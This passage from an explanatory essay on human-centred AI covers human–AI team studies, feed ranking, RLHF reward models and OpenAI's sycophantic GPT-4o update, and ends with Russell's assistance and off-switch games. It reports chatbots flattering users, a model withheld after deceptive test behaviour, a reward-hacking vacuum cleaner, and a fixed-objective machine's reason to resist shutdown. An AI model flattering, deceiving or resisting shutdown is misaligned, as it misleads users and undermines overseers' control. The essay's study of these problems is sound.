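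Perhaps the experiments also gave people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants came for one session, judged about 30 cases without practice, and were never told which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the teams tended to beat the better of the human or AI alone by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback they fell short by 0.31.

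The favourable figure comes from 24 results and is statistically compatible with no gain. None of the studies varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. But feedback is a plausible explanation, because the recruiter can't learn when to defer to the program unless somebody tells her who turned out to be right. In real hiring she would rarely find out, since nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

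Complementarity does occur with current models. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a standard ordering algorithm and a language model. Their average score was 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 for the better of two alternatives, one without the person and one without the language model. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance in which people took part, but they worked on only three versions of the problem, so it may not hold for other patterns of demand.

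### What people can do afterwards

In the best-known experiment on learning, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared three ways of practising mathematics at a high school in Turkey. One group of students used an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, another used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not the answer, and a third practised without AI. Nearly a thousand students took part, according to Education Research Report's *AI Can Help or Harm Learning* (2025).

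KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils with no AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

A school that looked only at the practice problems would have judged both versions a success. The safeguards prevented most of the harm, which counts against Guest's view that language models displace skill in every case. But they produced no measurable gain in unaided ability, even though the tutor group had done by far the best in practice. The study covers one subject in one school, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. A newer tutor might teach better, but pupils might also do even less for themselves with a more capable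 chatbot. FutureEd reports that a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, adds to the evidence of harm, although it has not yet been peer reviewed.

Experienced professionals who rely on AI might lose skills they already have, while pupils who rely on a chatbot may never acquire them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such a loss among 19 doctors in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their four centres began using AI in late 2021 to point out polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction (Ynetnews, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). The doctors found adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

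That is a fall of six percentage points, and HMP Global Learning Network gives the margin of error as 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be small or large.

It is less certain whether AI caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues accounted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months. Other changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have contributed. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when they knew the AI was off, which would still harm patients whose adenomas they missed. A better test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and later compare doctors' unaided work there with that at the other centres. The recruiter's fall from 80 to 76 would need the same kind of comparison before anyone could attribute it to the program.

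### From written code to used software

Some gains in assisted performance never reach anyone else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers who seemed not to use AI at the time would have been a less reliable comparison, since many were probably using it privately.

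Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gain shrank steadily between the writing of code and the release of a product:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (without them = 1) |
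|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. Each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily AI's output can replace that effort, at 0.25. At any value below 1, even unlimited output from one stage can raise the next stage's output only up to a ceiling.

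Suppose, for illustration, that code *X* and human effort *H* count equally and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, their joint output is

*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Human effort becomes the bottleneck, as it did at the software company described earlier, where reviewers could not keep up with AI-written changes.

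Demirer and colleagues then asked whether the public used more software. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, new apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any marketplace. A larger share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its data leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be more useful. The study is also observational, although the developers it tracked showed no unusual trend before they adopted the tools. Still, a programmer's output is a poor guide to what other people gain from it.

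### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI research too often aims to replace people. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that this goal of imitating humans has shaped the field and could leave most people without economic power.

He argues that a machine that copies what workers already do can replace them, so they can demand less from employers, while a machine that lets workers do something new makes them more valuable, as a bulldozer does for someone who used to dig with a shovel. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth, but those who no longer contributed would depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines. The owners could use their wealth to gain political power, and everyone else would then be trapped, with no means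 of changing the arrangement. In the terms of the capability approach, people might be well fed and still have little control over their surroundings.

Brynjolfsson also thinks that augmentation creates more value than automation. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work they did, they would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. But people still have reasons to automate. Researchers like goals that humans have already shown to be achievable, managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work, and American tax law favours capital over labour. In 2021 the top federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

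He admits in a note that augmentation and automation are hard to tell apart in practice. In software development, for example, coding agents automate the writing of code, yet the findings of Demirer and colleagues imply that human effort at the later stages becomes more valuable as code becomes plentiful. The same tool can therefore automate a task and augment the person who does the rest of the job. This protects programmers only as long as AI can't take over those later stages too. The tool's effect on a worker's bargaining power depends on what remains scarce, which can change with the next model.

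### Testing people and AI together

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, test models without human participation. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, argue that this steers developers towards replacing people, and propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* sets out the method. The evaluator specifies who takes part and what training they have, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The paper then writes performance as *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives that of the AI alone. The recruiter scores 80 alone, the AI scores 85 alone, and together they score 83.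 Publishing all three scores lets readers see that the recruiter does better with the AI than alone, but that the AI does better without her.

With the formula, one can also ask how much each extra minute of human time adds, which a single score would hide. The recruiter might do worse than the program if she has ten seconds for each applicant and better if she has five minutes. In that case the remedy is to give her more time, but an employer who saw only the score of 83 might take her off the task instead.

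Studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly, and the lab reports that it is still preparing its own evaluations. Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) avoided the expense in *CentaurBench* by using a weaker AI model as the worker. On each of seven realistic work tasks, stronger models either did the job themselves or wrote advice for the weaker one, and a panel of AI judges compared the results. The model that did the work best also gave the best advice on only two of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without advice.

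So a model's rank on ordinary benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well it helps people. But a weak model may be unable to use advice that a person would find helpful, and unlike a person, it won't get bored or object. The result therefore can't replace a test with people, but it is a good reason to run one. *Position*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, similarly calls for testing people and AI together.

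Centaur evaluations measure how well people perform with AI. To measure their unaided ability, an evaluator would have to take the AI away afterwards and test them again, as Bastani and colleagues did. Such a test would have exposed the ordinary chatbot's weakness before a school adopted it.

### When keeping a person costs others

Advocates of human-centred AI usually respond to disappointing results by asking for better collaboration, which is reasonable while there is some prospect that people and AI together will do better than either alone. But where AI alone does better, keeping a person in the task makes the results worse, often for the people the system is meant to serve. When people joined the AI in spotting fake hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. If a doctor's involvement reduced the accuracy of reading medical scans by the same amount, four more patients in every hundred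 would receive a wrong result.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that on decisions with checkable answers, where AI is already stronger, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also rejects keeping a person "ceremonially 'in the loop'". Calling the recruiter's role human-centred isn't enough to defend it, because the applicants' interests count too.

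There are good reasons not to hand over every such task at once. The AI's advantage is usually an average over a fixed set of test cases, and the cases in actual use may differ. An average also doesn't show who the mistakes harm. The hiring program could be right more often than the recruiter but wrong mostly about people with foreign qualifications, whom she would have judged fairly. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance that researchers measured, and note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. If the fall in detection at the Polish centres does reflect lost skill, doctors who always work with AI may also be less able to notice its mistakes or take over when it fails.

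None of these reasons requires a person to decide every case. An employer could leave routine cases to the program and give the recruiter any appeals and the kinds of application she judges better than the program does. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided up the work did better relative to the stronger partner than teams that did not, though other differences between the studies may explain this. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate parts of the task in advance. The weekly sample suggested earlier would also keep the recruiter in practice. If she drew it from the whole list and wrote down her answers before seeing the program's, her employer would have up-to-date scores for both, provided someone later checked which answers were right.

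## When giving users what they choose does not serve them

Nobody can mark a news feed or a piece of personal advice right or wrong the way an employer can eventually check some hiring decisions, so the developers of these products rely on what users click, how long they watch and which answers they like. These choices show people's preferences and are often a fair guide to their interests too. Someone who abandons a dull article, for example, is probably right to do so. But choices become a poor guide when a system gets very good at producing them in ways that don't benefit the person.

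### How a feed learns from clicks

A recommender system ranks posts, videos or articles for each user. It predicts how the user will respond to each item and puts the highest-scoring items first. In April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including whether the user would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. In simplified form, such a system adds up its predictions:

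score = *w*<sub>like</sub> × *P*(like) + *w*<sub>reply</sub> × *P*(reply) + …

The company chooses the weights, *w*. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites Twitter's published code, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply 27. A photograph of a friend's garden has a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10. A political insult has a 1% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.28. The insult therefore ranks above the photograph, although the user is about five times as likely to respond to the photograph.

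This result can occur even when nobody at the company wants it and each step is reasonable. Managers want users to be glad they read the feed, but they can't observe gladness, so they record clicks and replies. Engineers train a model to predict those responses and build a feed that gets as many of them as possible. They then compare the new feed with the old one by counting responses and time spent, which repeats any error in the original measure, and nobody has found out whether users are better off.

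### The reward model behind preference training

Chatbot developers often use preference training, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

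The standard reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer 1 depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>:

*P*(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as the first reward pulls ahead.

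Suppose the recruiter has shouted at a colleague and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. One possible answer assures her that anyone under such pressure would have snapped. The other suggests that she apologise. If 100 people compare the two and 60 prefer the flattering one, the reward model fits their choices best when the formula gives 0.6. Solving for the difference gives

*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

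Although people split 60–40 in favour of flattery, a chatbot that always picks the answer with the highest reward will flatter every time. A 51–49 split would have the same effect.

Developers usually soften this by penalising the chatbot for straying from how it behaved before the training. With a penalty of strength *β*, the best strategy multiplies the chatbot's original odds of flattering by e<sup>0.41/*β*</sup>. If it started at even odds, a penalty of 1 leaves it flattering 60% of the time, which is how often the raters would choose flattery. A penalty of 0.1 leaves it flattering 98% of the time. So a slight preference for flattery among raters can do a lot of damage when developers train hard on it.

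The figure of 0.41 also leaves a good deal out. It would be the same if everybody found the flattery slightly more pleasant, or if 60 people wanted comfort and 40 badly wanted advice. And the raters made their choice before anyone could know whether the recruiter had apologised or how her colleague took it. (The assistance games behind human-compatible AI treat a choice as evidence of what a person wants, which the machine may have misread.)

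### What users of Twitter and X said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether an engagement-based feed shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

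Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. The political tweets that the algorithm picked were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its selection left people feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on. Time spent was therefore a misleading sign of what users wanted from political tweets, though it was roughly right for the feed as a whole.

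In autumn 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to rate how important 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, were to them. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed, and checked which posts X's "For You" feed promoted. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the feed promoted, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and −1 means they are opposites.

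The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans. Replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to slightly conflicted with their values. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of strong interest, it will show the user more posts that make them angry.

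That explanation is plausible but untested. It rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants, and replies were only 6.8% of the engagement the team recorded. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the data when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts were far more common than replies, and they showed the opposite. A person's values also differ from what they want to read. Someone who cares about nature may want to see posts by people who would pave it over, to argue with them.

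X may already have changed the system. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies. He said the company had since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, which by his own figure had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

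### The update that flattered

Preference training went wrong in a similar way at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

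According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment, and it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

The update then passed OpenAI's review. It did well on the standard tests, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but flattery works by pleasing people, so a test of whether they were pleased was unlikely to catch it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users'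 ratings.

OpenAI later said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. But OpenAI reasonably says that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and a developer who ignored ratings altogether would miss those complaints.

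### Flattery and personal advice

OpenAI's account can't show how flattery affects the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, after first measuring how common flattery was. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models said they were not in 51% of cases.

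In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version was set up to endorse what the person had done and another to be less agreeable. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training a model on user preferences can turn a difference of that size into habitual flattery.

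The experiment is more limited than the paper's title suggests. Everyone talked to either the more agreeable chatbot or the less agreeable one, so some of the difference may come from the less agreeable one nudging people towards an apology, and we don't know how people would have felt without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions after a single conversation about a fairly minor quarrel, and an intention to come back doesn't establish dependence.

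Ordinary use provides similar evidence. In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that risked distorting the user's picture of reality, or leading the user to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some cases, Claude wrote an entire personal message that the user seemed to send unchanged.

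Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this risk. Anthropic was studying its own product, and because the classifiers mostly detected potential for harm, the study doesn't show how many people were harmed. Even so, real users' ratings were a misleading guide to what served them, as they had been for OpenAI.

### Asking people what they would ideally want

If momentary choices mislead, developers could ask users for a more considered judgement. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would *ideally* want to, then trained one recommender to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The recommender trained on actual preferences was more likely to suggest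 an article about a paternity scandal, while the one trained on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips.

They then gave recommendations to 6,488 new participants. The comparison below covers the 2,504 for whom the two models disagreed. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to.

| What Khambatta and colleagues measured | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
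|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People would also have paid about a fifth more per month for the service that followed their ideals, but a company choosing by clicks would have picked the other service.

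The result is a little circular, because someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions may also think they ought to feel better off for reading about them. Participants read only one article, and nobody checked whether their finances improved. But when asked about enjoyment, people readily admitted to enjoying the articles they thought they ought to read less than the others, which suggests that they weren't simply giving the respectable answer.

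Ranking by considered preferences can also cause problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked participants' tweets by whether people said they wanted to see them, and the new feed was less angry and less partisan. The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The team had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might have included more tweets from civil opponents. Epstein, who built a browser extension with colleagues that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, told 404 Media that the prospect of "value echo chambers" was "very scary".

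A platform may lose less than it expects by offering a calmer feed. In an eight-week experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 politically affiliated users of the social network Bluesky to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed designed for greater diversity. The chronological and diversity feeds both gave people a good experience with less contentious content than the engagement-based feed. The larger obstacle may be a lack of data. Milli and colleagues point out that considered preferences are harder to predict because platforms receive far fewer survey answers than clicks.

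### Regret, and tests of the chatbot itself

Developers could also ask people later whether they regret a choice. By then the recruiter knows how her colleague reacted, which she couldn't have known when she rated the chatbot's answer. OpenAI promised something similar after the GPT-4o episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and says it will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

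A company that measures that satisfaction by how many people keep coming back will count dependence as success. Asking users directly is better, but regret takes time to appear and is hard to trace to one answer among hundreds. People must also find out that something went wrong before they can regret it. If the recruiter never apologises and her colleague grows distant, she may blame the colleague and remember the chatbot as her only support.

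Sharma and colleagues found that users' ratings dropped below the average when they appeared to have acted on judgements or advice that weren't really their own. But users who had come to believe something false and acted on it still rated the conversations favourably. Regret can therefore reveal bad advice when people notice its results, but it is a weak check on false beliefs.

A third approach tests how the chatbot behaves, without relying on users' verdicts. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure whether assistants support human agency, roughly a person's ability to direct their own life. It tests six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, keeping social boundaries and not manipulating the user's values. Language models write and check the simulated requests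 and grade the replies.

Support for agency was low to moderate across the assistants tested, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a developer that published only its total score would hide a serious weakness. A test like this could have caught the GPT-4o update before release, since it doesn't depend on anyone disliking flattery. But it involves no real users, and its makers had to decide what supporting agency means. Their definition may not suit a plumber who just wants a measurement converted from inches and doesn't want to be encouraged to learn how.

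### The paternalism objection

The plumber's annoyance raises the question, for all these remedies, of what entitles a designer to overrule a user's choice. A man who reads celebrity gossip after a hard day may know exactly what he needs. People also give survey answers that sound respectable, which is one reason that, as Milli and colleagues note, economists have generally trusted choices over statements. A company that gets used to discounting its users' choices may also be quickest to discount the ones that cost it money.

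The main reply is that considered preferences are still the user's own. Khambatta and colleagues' model learned what each person hoped to read, so someone who ideally wanted scandal would have got it. The researchers didn't decide that finance tips were better. A designer who follows such preferences helps users resist impulses they already want to resist, much as a friend does who has agreed to hide a smoker's cigarettes.

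Designers can't avoid influencing choices. A feed has to come in some order, and making a reply count for 27 likes was a design decision, just as changing that weight would be. The order may also affect what people choose later. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement, moved political opinions in a conservative direction and affected which accounts people followed. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects, so the size of this influence is uncertain and may vary by platform. Where it exists, users' clicks depend partly on what the system showed them before.

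Appealing to considered preferences also helps answer Ryan's objection that human-centred AI needs a theory of what is good for people. A critic of the video service that counts hours watched can ask viewers the next morning whether they are glad they stayed up, and can take their answer seriously without such a theory. But suppose a lonely man reflects carefully and says his best company is a chatbot that agrees with everything he says. His considered preferences give a critic of the chatbot no grounds to object. Sen's warning that people in poor circumstances learn to expect little applies here, but to use it the critic must claim to know something about a good life that the man does not.

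Designers can deal with most flattery without settling that question. They have a stronger case for changing a default than for removing an option, so a chatbot could give frank answers unless the user asks for something else. If the recruiter says she has had a terrible day and only wants to hear something kind, there is little reason to refuse her. But in the earlier example, she asked whether she had been wrong and took the flattering reply for an honest opinion. She probably wouldn't have wanted that reply if she had known that the chatbot would say much the same to anyone. A frank answer would not have overruled a choice she knowingly made. It might also have helped her colleague, who has an interest in the apology that measures of the recruiter's preferences would leave out.

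## Human-compatible AI: machines that are unsure what people want

The feed that ranks insults above garden photographs and the chatbot that flatters were both built to maximise a quantity that someone chose and a computer can count. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, doubts that choosing a better quantity would solve the problem. He wants developers to build machines that never treat their objective as settled.

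### The case against a fixed objective

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" that AI has followed since its beginnings, in which a system optimises a fixed, known objective. This works in chess, where the rules define exactly what counts as winning, but elsewhere people leave things out of the objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

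The owner of that vacuum cleaner can unplug it and write a better rule, but Russell is worried about machines that are too capable for this to work. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, adapted from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), argues that people can neither specify an objective completely nor foresee the harm a superhuman machine would do by pursuing a wrong one. It gives the present-day example of social media, where it says algorithms learned to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences. The experiment on X's feed described earlier supports the claim that the algorithm moved users' opinions, but it doesn't show that the algorithm did so because people with the new opinions click more.

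In one of Russell's thought experiments, a robot removes acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in 2019 that a machine with general intelligence would have the common sense and social judgement to hold back. But a machine can know what people value without acting on it. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users, for example, could probably have explained why flattery makes for bad advice. More recently, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it was deceptive in tests. Russell commented, "I think it's about time", in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

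### Three principles

*Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles, which Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates. In slightly shortened form they are:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

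Russell means these principles as guidance for developers, not as rules to program into the machine. By "preferences" he means everything a person might care about, however far in the future, which is much broader than what the person clicks on or asks for. "Behaviour" is just as broad and includes any choice between options. Clicking, complaining and deleting the app are therefore all evidence about what someone wants.

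Russell also wants the machine to give every logically possible preference some probability, however small, because it can't learn of a preference it has ruled out completely, whatever the evidence. Such a machine will, in his words, "respond to human values and needs, whatever they are". One of those needs may be to manage without help. Russell compares the machine to a parent who at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces. Holding back in this way would also protect pupils' ability to work unaided, which those with an ordinary chatbot failed to develop.

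Much of the research on these principles comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell and other academics founded at Berkeley in 2016 and which he directs. It also has members at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. CHAI describes its goal as turning AI away from "the capability to achieve arbitrary objectives" and towards "provably beneficial" behaviour, which it says requires social science because what is beneficial depends on people. A proof that a machine is beneficial is about a mathematical model of a person and a machine, so it applies to real people only as far as they resemble the model.

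### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues provided the model. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and most researchers now call it the assistance game. They started from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and works out which reward function would explain the person's behaviour. (A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number.)

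Inverse reinforcement learning has two faults. If a robot watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. This is easy to correct. A harder fault to correct is that the method assumes the person does the task efficiently. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee teaches the robot very little, whereas a good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

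An assistance game has two players, a human (H) and a robot (R), and the following parts:

- a set of states, *S*, each describing a situation the two could be in;
- the actions open to each player, *A*<sup>H</sup> and *A*<sup>R</sup>;
- transition probabilities, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>), which give the chance of each next state once both have acted;
- a reward, *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; *θ*), which is the same for both players and depends on a parameter, *θ*, that only the human knows;
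- a starting distribution, *P*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *θ*), which gives the robot its first belief about *θ*;
- a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, *t*, both players see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises the expected total:

E[ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sup>H</sup><sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sup>R</sup><sub>*t*</sub>; *θ*) ]

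The robot can't see *θ*, but it can see what the human does, and it revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in *θ* ∝ old belief in *θ* × *P*(*a*<sup>H</sup> | *s*, *θ*)

An action therefore counts in favour of whichever values of *θ* made it likely.

The robot's reward depends on *θ*, so it has a reason to ask a question when the answer could improve its next action by enough to outweigh the interruption. This definition needs no separate rule for asking questions. The human has a matching reason to teach the robot.

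Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51, about 4 more.

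They also ran a simulation with 500 different reward functions, in which a robot learned from a demonstration how to move around a grid. It did better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after efficient ones. A computer generated both kinds, so the result doesn't show that people teach this way.

Teaching also fails if the robot doesn't recognise it as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks and have so far put one block on top of another. The person may want a tall shape, which still needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. She may instead want a second shape, for which the next block must go at the side.

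Suppose she wants the second shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25. She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have done the same half the time, so the robot's belief in the second shape rises only to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.4,

and the robot finishes the tall shape. Putting the block on top would have misled it even more, so she has no move that gets her what she wants.

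Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses her moves to be understood. A person who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top, which can't mean anything else, so a block at the side must mean the second shape. They prove that in a certain class of games one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best strategy. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found the same pattern of teaching and interpreting in the solutions to larger games. A real person may place a block without thinking about how the robot will read it. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that looks for such signals still gives her more influence over the result.

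### Why the machine would let someone switch it off

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the machine's uncertainty about its objective removes that reason.

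In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *u* to a human. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. She knows *u*, but the robot has only a belief about it.

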